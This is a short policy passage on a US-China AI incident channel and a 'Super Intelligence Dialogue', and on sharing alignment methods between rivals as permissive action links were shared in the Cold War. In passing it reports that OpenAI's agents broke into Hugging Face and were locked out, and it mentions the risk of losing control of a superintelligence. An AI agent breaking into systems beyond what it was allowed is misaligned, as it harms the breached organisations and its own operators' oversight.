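After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, when the two governments clashed again over rented chips.

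If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have mistaken it for an attack by the American government. A message from Washington through the incident channel could have prevented a dangerous response, but only once Washington knew what had happened. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until a week after Hugging Face locked them out.

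States could also use the dialogue to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share alignment methods for the same reason, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing these methods would not require inspections or much trust. However, methods that make an AI system more reliable also make it more useful to an army, so each side may be tempted to keep the best ones to itself.
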